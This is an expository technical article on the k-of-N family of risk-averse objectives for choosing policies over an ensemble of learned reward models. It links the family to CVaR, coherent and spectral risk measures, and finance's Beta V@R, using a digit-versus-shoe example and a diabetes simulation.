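# Average, worst-half and worst-tenth policies over an ensemble of reward models: the k-of-N family and risk aversion

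## Reward models, ensembles and the question of how to combine them

The k-of-N family is a set of rules for deciding how an artificial agent should act when its learned estimates of what is good disagree. The agent draws N of the estimates at random, scores each behaviour by the average of its k lowest ratings, and looks for the behaviour with the highest score. If k equals N, every estimate counts and disagreement has no effect. If k is small relative to N, the agent becomes cautious. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) introduced the family.

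The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a number. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. The *expected return* of a policy is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, who combined k-of-N with learned reward estimates, write it as

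$$v(\pi; r) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} r_i\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r is the reward function and r_i is the reward at step i. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and the factor in front keeps the return on the same scale as a single reward. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts and the problem becomes a one-off choice. The return depends on r as well as π, and k-of-N is useful only because the same policy can have a high value under one reward function and a low value under another.

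Often nobody can write the reward function down, or the agent observes rewards only during training. In these cases a *reward model*, a learned function, predicts how good an action or response is. When training supplies actual rewards, the usual method is regression, which adjusts a neural network until the squared difference between its predictions and the observed rewards is small. For language models, there is no observed reward for something like the quality of a summary, so people compare pairs of responses, and the reward model is trained to make their choices as probable as possible. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formula, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

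### A shoe among the digits

A small task from Mohammedalamen and colleagues shows what can go wrong with a single reward model. An agent sees a handwritten digit, one of 60,000 training images in the MNIST collection, and chooses among eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, called "ask for help", always gives 0.25. The agent knows the actions only by number, so nothing marks the eleventh as safe. After training, the agent gets no more feedback and sees a picture of a shoe.

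A policy that follows the highest prediction of one reward model picks help on less than 2% of clothing images and guesses a digit on the rest, even though help looks like the sensible choice. Help has earned a reward of 0.25 on every image so far, while any given digit action has earned a reward on about one image in ten. Someone who thought that clothing images carried no information about digits would therefore value each digit action at about 0.1. But the network has to output a prediction for each of the ten digit actions whatever the image shows, and the policy guesses a digit if any one of those predictions exceeds 0.25.

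Training a model on digits does little to determine its outputs for shoes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions fit equally well. In machine learning, which solution training returns depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights. The solutions can behave very differently away from the training data.

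Language reward models show the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. On a Reddit summarisation task, the 25 reward models of the largest size predicted human preferences with similar accuracy (mean 71.4%, standard deviation 0.8 points). But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

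Optimisation makes the problem worse, because it moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the training data. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which a policy's score under a learned reward model still rises while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they optimised by sampling n responses and keeping the top-scoring one, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. More preference data delays overoptimisation, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in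 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### An ensemble as a belief

If many reward models fit the data, one response is to train many and see where they differ. An *ensemble* is a set of reward models for the same task that differ in random seed or data. For the digit task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks of identical design on the same images, each with its own random starting weights and shuffled image order. This took about 50 hours of GPU time per experiment. The networks give nearly the same predictions on digits, but their predictions for the ten digit actions spread out when the image is a shoe.

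The networks' predictions for help do not spread out. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *Learning to Be Cautious*, explain that training commonly favours small weights. For an action whose reward never changes, this means shrinking the final weights towards zero and letting a constant term supply the value 0.25. Every network does this, so they all predict about 0.25 for help on any image. This agreement is also an extrapolation, since no training image showed that the reward for help is 0.25 on a shoe. The networks agree because training biases them all towards simple functions, which happens to work well here.

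The spread matters because the agent can treat it as a *belief*, or probability distribution over reward functions. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the candidates and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Large networks make the exact calculation infeasible, so the ensemble approximates the posterior. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that each network "acts like a sample from a posterior with an implicit prior". *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) formalizes this further by replacing the true posterior with equal point masses, one at each separately trained solution.

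Trained ensemble members may not act like posterior samples. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that they are exact posterior samples in one case, that of linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Their method adds fresh noise to each member's training targets and pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior. The 2,000 digit networks were trained with neither step in the basic task, and they are not linear. Osband and colleagues warn that, without an explicit prior, an ensemble that has only ever seen zero reward may predict zero everywhere, including in states that no member has visited. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add that ordinary ensemble training does not guarantee diversity. Members can collapse onto the same function, and larger networks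 make this more likely.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, report more encouraging results. An ensemble that varies only the seed captures the variation in predictions due to randomness in training, but not the variation due to which data happened to be sampled. Jain and Bates estimated both on four classification tasks, and the variation from data sampling was always smaller. It was roughly 11% of the size of the variation from training for a standard set of photographs in ten classes, 30% for the much larger ImageNet collection, 37% for news articles and 66% for skin lesions, where there were only 900 training images. These percentages may not carry over from classifiers to reward models, but they suggest that a seed-only ensemble understates uncertainty most when data are scarce.

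So the belief is an approximation, probably too narrow in places. For k-of-N, Chen and Bowling assume no particular shape for the distribution, only that the agent can draw samples from it. But a robust rule can guard only against possibilities that the samples contain, so k-of-N still depends heavily on what the belief covers.

### Ignorance and chance

The uncertainty here is *epistemic*, which means it comes from lack of knowledge, whereas *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, while no amount of reading would help them predict the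 toss.

The two distributions also behave differently as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues show that if someone tosses a coin many times and sees equal numbers of heads and tails, their belief about the coin's bias narrows around one half, while the distribution of the next toss stays split between heads and tails. k-of-N concerns the first kind of distribution, because expected return already averages over random outcomes and the remaining uncertainty is about which reward function is right.

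In the shoe task, the image and the action determine the reward, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty. A method that only avoids variable payoffs would therefore keep guessing digits. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that is forced to choose. It does matter when the agent can decline, wait or gather information, and asking for help is one such option.

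The distinction is less clean than these examples suggest. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities, and that two concepts are too few to cover them all. For k-of-N, it is enough to define epistemic uncertainty narrowly, as the spread of the belief over reward functions.

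### Average case, worst half and worst tenth

An ensemble of reward models does not by itself determine which policy an agent should choose. With N = 10, the agent draws ten reward models from its belief and calculates the value of a policy under each. The *average-case* policy (10-of-10) has the highest mean value over all ten models. The *worst-half* policy (5-of-10) has the highest mean value over the five models that give it the lowest values, and the *worst-tenth* policy (1-of-10) has the highest value under the single model that gives it the lowest value. Each of these values is averaged over repeated draws of ten, so no single unlucky draw determines the choice. The names are approximate, because the lowest of ten random draws need not come from the bottom tenth of the belief.

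Some invented numbers show how the three policies can differ. Suppose ten reward models predict rewards of 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 for the action "six" on the shoe, and all ten predict 0.25 for help.

| Models that count | Value of guessing "six" | Value of help | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.25 | "six" |
| Worst five | 0.34 | 0.25 | "six" |
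| Worst one | 0.00 | 0.25 | help |

With these numbers, the agent asks for help only under the worst-tenth rule. If the five lowest predictions for guessing were each 0.10 lower, it would also ask under the worst-half rule (0.24 for guessing against 0.25 for help), but it would still guess under the average, where guessing scores 0.57. Asking for help compares better under the more cautious rules because the models' predictions for it agree, so no one has to tell the agent that asking is safe.

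The set of k worst models can change when the policy changes, because the models that rate "six" lowest may rate "zero" fairly highly.

Chen and Bowling had medicine in mind, where a treatment policy that is best on average over the plausible models of a disease may still leave a substantial minority of patients with poor outcomes. A doctor might accept a somewhat lower average to avoid that. Chen and Bowling treat the whole environment as uncertain, including how actions change the state, while Mohammedalamen and colleagues treat only the rewards as uncertain.

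*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes related rules for language models, scoring each response by the lowest reward that any ensemble member gives it, or by the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement. The first rule resembles a worst-case k-of-N policy, but it picks the worst model separately for each response, whereas k-of-N picks its worst models once for the whole policy.

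## The k-of-N objective and the weight it gives each percentile

Any rule for handling disagreement among reward models has to settle how much each model should count. Take one fixed policy and rank every reward model in the belief by the value it gives that policy. A model's *percentile*, η, is its place in the ranking, from 0 for the model that rates the policy worst to 1 for the model that rates it best. Chen and Bowling use the term *percentile measure* for a set of weights over these places. If a density g(η) describes the weights, and q_π(η) is the value of policy π under the model at percentile η, the agent looks for the policy with the highest

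$$J_g(\pi) = \int_0^1 g(\eta)\, q_\pi(\eta)\, d\eta$$

The density integrates to 1, so this is a weighted average of the policy's values. The weights belong to places in the ranking, and each policy has its own ranking. (The main formula in Chen and Bowling's paper, as printed, counts percentiles from the best model, but their text and figures count from the worst, as here.)

### Four weightings of the same values

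The ten invented predictions for guessing "six" on the shoe (0.00, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) can serve as a complete belief if all ten are equally likely. Four standard objectives give this guess four different scores.

*Expected value* uses a flat density, g(η) = 1, and the score is the plain mean, 0.62.

The *worst case* puts all the weight on percentile 0, for a score of 0.00. This is the traditional objective in robust planning, which starts from a set of possible environments without probabilities. Chen and Bowling object that it ignores how likely the worst environment is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of an agent that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it might be lava. The worst case also makes little sense for a belief such as a normal distribution, where some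 other model always gives a lower value.

A *single percentile*, known in finance as value at risk, puts all the weight on one place in the ranking. At the 25th percentile the score is 0.40, and it would still be 0.40 if the two predictions below it were both −5. Optimising a single percentile is also intractable in general, unlike the other three objectives.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α has density 1/α over the worst α share of the belief and zero above it. At level 0.5 the score is the mean of the five lowest predictions, 0.34. At level 0.25 the ten models do not divide evenly, and Brown and colleagues use a definition that copes with this. In the notation used here it is

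$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - v)\big]\right)$$

where v is the policy's value under a randomly drawn model. The best σ in the example is 0.40 and the score is 0.16, which is what one gets by counting the two lowest predictions in full and the third by half. Brown and colleagues write the level as 1 − α, so their CVaR at 0.9 is CVaR at 0.1 here.

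The weights can take shapes other than these four. Brown and colleagues maximise a blend of expected return and CVaR, whose density steps down at α but stays above zero, so good outcomes still count. The density of the k-of-N measures slopes down instead of dropping in a single step.

### From a sampling procedure to a density

In symbols, a policy's k-of-N score is

$$J_{k,N}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{(i)}(\pi)\right]$$

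Here v₍ᵢ₎(π) is the i-th lowest of the N sampled values, and the expectation is over repeated draws. Chen and Bowling describe a procedure that picks one of the k lowest values at random after each draw instead of averaging them. Over many draws, the picked values average to the same score.

To see which percentile measure this is, work out how often the procedure picks a model at percentile η. A randomly drawn model is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, whatever the shape of the belief, because a tenth of the belief lies in each tenth of the ranking by definition. Drawing N models is therefore like dropping N points at random on a line from 0 to 1. (Ties do no harm, since tied models give the policy the same value.)

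Suppose one of the points lands at η. It is among the k lowest if at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 points land below it. Each of them does so with probability η, independently of the rest, so the number below follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N − 1 tosses of a coin that comes up heads with probability η. If the point is among the k lowest, the procedure picks it with probability 1/k. Any of the N points could have been the one that landed at η, which gives a factor of N:

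$$g(\eta) = \frac{N}{k}\; P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(N-1,\ \eta) \le k-1\big)$$

The weights in this formula depend only on k and N, not on the belief or the policy. Chen and Bowling state the same result as g(η) ∝ 1 − I_η(k, N − k), where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard way of writing binomial probabilities. The binomial form also gives the constant of proportionality and covers k = N, where the beta function is undefined.

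If k = N, the condition always holds, because no more than N − 1 of the other N − 1 points can land below η. The density is then 1 at every percentile and the objective is expected value. If k = 1, none of the other points may land below η, and the density is

$$g(\eta) = N(1-\eta)^{N-1}$$

For 1-of-10, the weight is 10 at the bottom of the ranking, 3.9 at the 10th percentile, 1.3 at the 20th and 0.02 at the median.

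Every k-of-N density starts at N/k, as does CVaR at level k/N. CVaR stays at that height up to percentile k/N and then drops to zero, whereas the k-of-N density declines gradually and leaves some weight above k/N. The k-of-N density never rises, so a model under which the policy does better never gets more weight than one under which it does worse. Expected value, the worst case and CVaR share this property, but an objective that uses a single percentile above 0 does not. Chen and Bowling suggest that this property separates the tractable objectives from the intractable ones.

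### How cautious are the usual settings?

Mohammedalamen and colleagues used 10-of-10 as the average case, 5-of-10 for marginal robustness, 1-of-10 for moderate robustness and 1-of-20 for the most robustness. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) keeps 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 for a later system with 500 reward models, and describes k = N as risk-neutral.

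The first gives the total weight on the worst share t of the belief. Out of N draws, a binomial number with parameters N and t fall in that share, and at most k of them count:

$$W(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\mathrm{Binomial}(N,t),\ k)\big]}{k}$$

The mean percentile under the k-of-N weight density is (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)). N points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 divide the interval into N + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the i-th lowest point is at i/(N + 1) on average. Averaging this over the k lowest points gives the formula.

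| Objective | Density at the bottom | Weight on worst 5% | Weight on worst 10% | Weight on worst 50% | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.500 |
| 5-of-10 | 2 | 10% | 20% | 88% | 0.273 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 0.250 |
| 1-of-10 | 10 | 40% | 65% | 99.9% | 0.091 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.050 |
| 1-of-20 | 20 | 64% | 88% | over 99.9% | 0.048 |

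The name "worst-half" suits 5-of-10 fairly well, because the objective puts 88% of its weight on the worst half and weights the bottom tenth almost identically to exact CVaR. "Worst-tenth" is a looser name for 1-of-10, which puts only 65% of its weight on the worst tenth.

The last column can be used to convert roughly between k-of-N measures and CVaR. Exact CVaR at level α has mean percentile α/2, so a k-of-N measure has the same mean percentile as CVaR at level (k + 1)/(N + 1). If a policy's value rises linearly with the percentile, the two scores are identical. By this conversion, 1-of-10 corresponds to the worst 18% of the belief and 1-of-20 to the worst 9.5%, so 1-of-20 is the better choice for optimizing the worst tenth. The scores can differ when value doesn't rise linearly, because 1-of-20 puts 64% of its weight on the worst twentieth, compared with 50% for exact CVaR at the 10% level.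 It also puts 12% of its weight outside the worst tenth.

The difference between exact CVaR and k-of-N can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent's belief puts 90% probability on reward models that predict a reward of 1 for guessing "six" on some image and 10% on models that predict 0, and every model predicts 0.25 for asking for help. Under exact CVaR at 0.1, guessing scores 0, so the agent asks for help. Under 1-of-10, guessing scores 0 if any of the ten sampled models predicts 0, and 1 otherwise. The chance that none predicts 0 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so guessing scores 0.35 on average and the agent guesses. Under 1-of-20, the average falls to 0.12 and the agent asks for help.

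All of this assumes fresh draws from a belief much larger than N. Mohammedalamen and colleagues had 2,000 networks, so they could use up to 20 new ones in each of 100 rounds of optimisation. If someone has only ten reward models and ranks all ten every time, the lowest is exactly the worst tenth of that ensemble, with no blurring. But the ensemble is itself one random draw from the wider set of models that training could have produced, and it may contain none from the bottom tenth of that set. The blurred weights in the table average over many such draws, whereas the result from a fixed ensemble depends on a single draw.

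### Larger samples at the same ratio

Raising k and N in the same proportion sharpens the boundary. The 1-of-10 objective puts 65% of the weight on the worst tenth, 10-of-100 puts 88% there, and 100-of-1000 puts 96%. As N grows, the density approaches the step function of CVaR at level k/N.

Convergence is slow, however. The weight that falls past the boundary equals the average distance between a binomial count and its mean, divided by 2k. That distance grows like √k, so the weight past the boundary shrinks like 1/√k, and halving it takes about four times as many models in each draw.

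Raising N alone instead moves the objective from the average towards the worst case, as in the sequence 1-of-1, 1-of-2, 1-of-5, 1-of-10. With k = 1, the objective approaches the worst case itself as N grows. An agent can therefore change its overall caution by the same amount in different ways, and k/N does not fully describe the result. In the example above, guessing scores 0.12 under both 1-of-20 and 10-of-100, although the first ratio is half the second.

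### Why disagreement drops out of the average

If the agent knows the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, it can find the average-case policy using only the mean reward function instead of its whole belief over reward functions. None of the more risk-averse policies have this property.

The reason is that a policy's value is linear in the reward. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. Then

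$$v(\pi; r) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The shares depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward function. Taking the mean over the belief therefore touches only r:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[v(\pi; r)\big] = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big] = v(\pi; \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the mean reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved this for environments with finitely many states. Their agent infers a distribution over rewards from an expert's behaviour, and the result spares it a difficult search, because it can average the rewards first and then plan in the ordinary way. An appendix to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the proof to continuous states and to any distribution over reward functions, provided that returns are bounded.

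The 1-of-1, 10-of-10 and 1000-of-1000 objectives are therefore the same, and the spread of the belief does not affect them. If all ten predictions for "six" were 0.62 instead of ranging from 0.00 to 1.00, the average-case score of guessing would still be 0.62, but the mean of the five lowest would rise from 0.34 to 0.62, and the lowest from 0.00 to 0.62.

The average-case policy differs from the policy that a single trained network would produce, because averaging smooths out the networks' individual errors and the mean may favour an action that few of them rank first. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compare their 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies with a policy trained on one original reward model. Any difference they find could come from averaging over several models as well as from caution, and only a k = N policy from the same ensemble would separate the two effects.

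With k < N the shortcut fails, because which k models score lowest depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models are equally likely, one predicting 1 for "six" and 0 for "zero", and the other predicting the reverse. The mean model gives both guesses 0.5, so an average-case agent is indifferent between guessing "six", guessing "zero" and tossing a coin to choose. Under 1-of-2, always guessing "six" scores 1 only if both draws are the first model, so its expected score is 0.25. Tossing a coin is worth 0.5 under both models, so it scores 0.5. The cautious agent therefore strictly prefers to randomise. No single reward function could give it that preference, because under any one reward function some fixed choice does at least as well as a mixture.

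The identity also fails when the dynamics are uncertain, even for the average. Suppose a treatment has to work twice in a row, and its success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average probability of two successes is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, but a planner that first averages the success rate to 0.5 gets 0.25. The results differ because computing values over several steps involves multiplying transition probabilities, and the mean of a product is generally not the product of the means.

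### The diabetes experiment

Chen and Bowling tested their objectives on a problem of this harder kind, a simplified model of a diabetic patient's day. Its 9 states combine low, medium or high blood glucose with a small, regular or large meal. At each of three mealtimes the agent chooses one of three insulin levels, so the horizon is 3 steps. Medium glucose has the highest average reward, and low glucose, which can be dangerous, has the most uncertain one. The rewards come from normal distributions and the transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over sets of probabilities. A random factor common to all states makes some simulated patients respond to insulin more predictably than others.

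They computed 1-of-1, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies, along with the best policy for the mean environment, in which every reward and transition probability is set to its average. They then ran all four on more than 10,000 newly sampled patients and plotted each policy's value at every percentile.

The policy for the mean environment did poorly. The 1-of-1 policy beat it at almost every percentile, although both aim at average performance. If the dynamics had been known and only the rewards uncertain, the two would have had the same objective. Here the 1-of-1 policy had two advantages. It was optimised for the actual range of patients, and it could use a patient's earlier responses to judge how that patient reacts to insulin, whereas the best policy for a single known environment needs only the current state and the time. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

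The two cautious policies have the same ratio, k/N = 0.2. In this one synthetic problem, the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than 1-of-5 on the lowest fifth of patients but worse by a larger amount at higher percentiles, so it was not obviously the better choice. The weights explain the direction of this difference. Both densities start at 5, but 1-of-5 puts 67% of its weight on the worst fifth and 10-of-50 puts 89% there. At the 30th percentile, 1-of-5 still has a density of 1.2, compared with about 0.24 for 10-of-50. The 10-of-50 objective therefore gives little incentive to protect patients just outside the worst fifth.

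## Why k-of-N is a form of risk aversion, and whether it is rational

When k is below N, a reward model gets more weight the worse it rates the policy. Before Chen and Bowling's paper, finance researchers had developed a theory of such weights to describe investors who dislike losses, and it covers k-of-N exactly. The theory specifies the kind of risk aversion the objective expresses, but whether an agent should be risk-averse about its reward models is a separate question for decision theory.

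### Coherent and spectral measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four desirable properties for a measure of financial risk and called the measures that have them *coherent*. The properties are easier to read for a score, where higher is better, than for a risk. Let X and Y be the values of two policies, each of which varies from one reward model to another. A score J is coherent if

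- J(X) ≤ J(Y) whenever X ≤ Y under every reward model;
- J(X + c) = J(X) + c for any constant c;
- J(hX) = hJ(X) for any positive number h;
- J(X + Y) ≥ J(X) + J(Y).

Value at risk, which depends on a single percentile, lacks the fourth property. *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks* (Cherny and Madan, 2006) repeats an example from Artzner and colleagues that can be restated in terms of a firm with 25 traders. Exactly one of 25 equally likely disasters will happen, and each trader earns 1 unless their own disaster happens, in which case they lose 100. At the 5% level, value at risk ignores an event with a probability of 4%, so every trader seems to earn a safe 1. But the firm always loses 76, because 24 traders earn 1 and one loses 100. A 1-of-20 score reflects the possible loss, giving each trader about −55.

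The third and fourth properties matter to an agent mainly because of mixed policies. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow, the mixture's value under each reward model is the average of the two policies' values. Together, the two properties guarantee that the mixture's score is at least the average of the two policies' scores. This is why the 1-of-2 agent in the earlier example could gain by tossing a coin between "six" and "zero".

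The fourth property holds for k-of-N. In any draw of N reward models, some k models give X + Y its k lowest values. The values those models give X add up to at least as much as the k lowest values of X, and the same is true of Y.

In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (2001), which became *Spectral measures of risk* (2002), Acerbi proved that a weighted average over percentiles is coherent if and only if the weights are never negative, never increase from worse percentiles to better ones, and integrate to 1. Acerbi calls these measures *spectral* and summarizes the rule as "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". The k-of-N measures are spectral because their weights form a density that never rises with the percentile.

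The same condition matters for computation. Chen and Bowling proved that an agent can efficiently approximate the best policy for any density that never increases and is reasonably smooth.

Coherence does not determine how steeply the weights should fall. According to Acerbi, there is no financial reason to prefer a particular curve, and each investor picks one to suit their own attitude to risk. The 10-of-10, 5-of-10, 1-of-10 and 1-of-20 objectives are all coherent, so coherence is no basis for choosing between them.

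### The same objective under other names

Cherny and Madan defined the k-of-N objective in 2006, six years before Chen and Bowling. Their *Beta V@R* takes α independent draws of a portfolio's profit and averages the β lowest. With N for α and k for β, this is the k-of-N score, and the density they derive is the same binomial expression. Chen and Bowling cite Acerbi but not Cherny and Madan, so they probably found the family independently. Cherny and Madan's draws represent possible market movements, while Chen and Bowling's represent possible versions of an environment the agent does not know. Cherny and Madan valued the family partly because it is easy to estimate from past data. With β = 1, one only has to find the smallest number in each batch, without sorting the whole series.

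They also showed that Beta V@R is a blend of CVaR scores at different levels. In the notation used here,

$$J_{k,N}(\pi) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(\pi)\, f(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

where f is the density of a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution and k is less than N. The mean of that distribution is (k + 1)/(N + 1), which explains the rough conversion between k-of-N and CVaR given earlier. For 1-of-10, only about 26% of the blend comes from levels of 10% or below. The formula also works when k and N are not whole numbers, so caution can vary continuously between, say, 1-of-10 and 2-of-10.

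*Weighted V@R and its Properties* studies such blends in general and describes them as smoother than CVaR. Cherny and Madan mention a practical consequence, which is that blending makes diversification strictly beneficial. If the reward models do not all rank two policies in the same order, mixing the policies gives a k-of-N score strictly above the weighted average of their separate scores. Under plain CVaR the two values can be equal, which may leave the agent with several equally good policies.

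The k = 1 case is known as MINVAR, one of four performance measures that Cherny and Madan (2009) introduced in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*. Eberlein and Madan (2009) explain in *Maximally Acceptable Portfolios* that MINVAR at level x is the expected minimum of x + 1 independent draws when x is a whole number, so level 9 is the 1-of-10 objective. Cherny and Madan measure how good an investment is by the highest level at which it still has a non-negative expected value, rather than fixing the level in advance.

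The same idea applies to the shoe. If we treat the ten invented predictions for "six" as the whole belief and draw from them with replacement, the expected minimum is 0.62 for one draw, 0.44 for two, 0.33 for three, 0.26 for four and 0.22 for five. Help is always worth 0.25, so guessing is better under 1-of-4 but not under 1-of-5. Before settling on N, a designer could use the N at which the choice switches to see how much caution it takes to change a decision.

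### An adversary with a limited budget

Every coherent score has a second description, due to Artzner and colleagues. The agent considers a set of alternative probability distributions, calculates the expected value under each, and takes the lowest. For CVaR at level k/N, the set contains every distribution that gives each reward model at most N/k times its original probability:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{k/N}(\pi) = \min_{Q \,\le\, (N/k)P} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[v(\pi; r)\big]$$

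Here P is the agent's belief and Q is the alternative. We can imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses Q by shifting probability towards the reward models that rate the policy worst. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of the worst model by N/k, then that of the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. The models included in Q then make up the worst k/N of the agent's original belief.

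In the example with ten equally likely predictions, each starts with a probability of 0.1. At level 0.25, the adversary can raise each probability to at most 0.4. It gives 0.4 to the prediction of 0.00, 0.4 to the prediction of 0.20, and the remaining 0.2 to the prediction of 0.40. The expected value is 0.16, which matches the CVaR calculated earlier.

This description gives a short proof that a policy's k-of-N score is never below its CVaR at level k/N. The k-of-N density never exceeds N/k and integrates to 1, so the k-of-N score is the expected value under one of the distributions available to the adversary. The adversary picks the distribution with the lowest expected value, which cannot be higher than the k-of-N score. Because the k-of-N weights also favour low values, the score cannot exceed the plain average either:

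$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{k/N}(\pi) \;\le\; J_{k,N}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[v(\pi; r)\big]$$

If k is less than N, both inequalities are strict unless the policy has the same value under essentially every reward model. For guessing "six", with the ten predictions as the whole belief, the worst-tenth average is 0.00, the 1-of-10 score is 0.095 and the overall average is 0.62. The 1-of-10 score is therefore too optimistic for a designer who wants assurance about the worst tenth of the belief.

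The k-of-N objective also has an adversary, but with a tighter limit on how much it can change the probabilities. A result in Cherny and Madan's paper implies that this adversary can give a group of reward models with total probability t at most W(t), the weight that k-of-N puts on the worst share t. Under 1-of-10, it can raise a group's probability from 10% to at most 65%, or from 1% to at most 9.6%.

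Neither adversary can give much weight to a very rare catastrophe. Suppose one reward model in a thousand gives a policy a value of −100 and the others give it 1. The average is 0.90 and the 1-of-10 score is about −0.01. The catastrophe lowers the 1-of-10 score about ten times as much as it lowers the average, and that ratio cannot exceed ten however rare or severe the catastrophe is. Eberlein and Madan criticise MINVAR for this limit, because many investors' aversion to large losses would exceed any fixed cap. For their portfolios they use a related measure whose weights grow without limit towards the worst outcomes.

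*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves a similar equivalence for chance events in the world. An adversary alters the transition probabilities at every step, but a budget limits its total changes over the whole trajectory, so it cannot force the worst outcome every time. Minimising the CVaR of the cost is then the same as minimising the expected cost against this adversary. In both cases, a preference about risk is mathematically identical to a precaution against errors in the probabilities.

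### Weighting by rank and bending the values

In the usual economic account of risk aversion, an expected-utility maximiser applies a function u to each outcome, regardless of the outcome's rank, and maximises the mean of u. If u is concave (it flattens as outcomes improve), a loss lowers u more than an equal gain raises it, so the agent turns down some gambles with a favourable average.

In the 1980s the economists John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed alternatives to expected utility theory in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. Quiggin's theory, *rank-dependent expected utility*, allows both a utility curve and rank-based weights. Yaari's *dual theory* keeps only the weights and treats outcomes linearly. The k-of-N objective is a case of Yaari's theory, with reward models in place of outcomes. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free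 Newsvendor Problem* (2025) draws the same connection between coherent risk measures and dual utility for the problem of how much stock a seller should order.

The two kinds of aversion behave differently when the reward models disagree only slightly. Suppose two equally likely reward models give a policy the values m + s and m − s. Its 1-of-2 score is m − s/2, so halving the disagreement halves the penalty. A smooth utility curve is nearly straight over short distances, and its penalty is roughly proportional to s², so halving the disagreement cuts the penalty to about a quarter. A k-of-N agent will therefore give up some average reward to avoid even slight disagreement, while an agent with a gently curved utility function will give up almost none.

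No utility function reproduces k-of-N with k below N, because k-of-N violates the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion should not reverse the preference.

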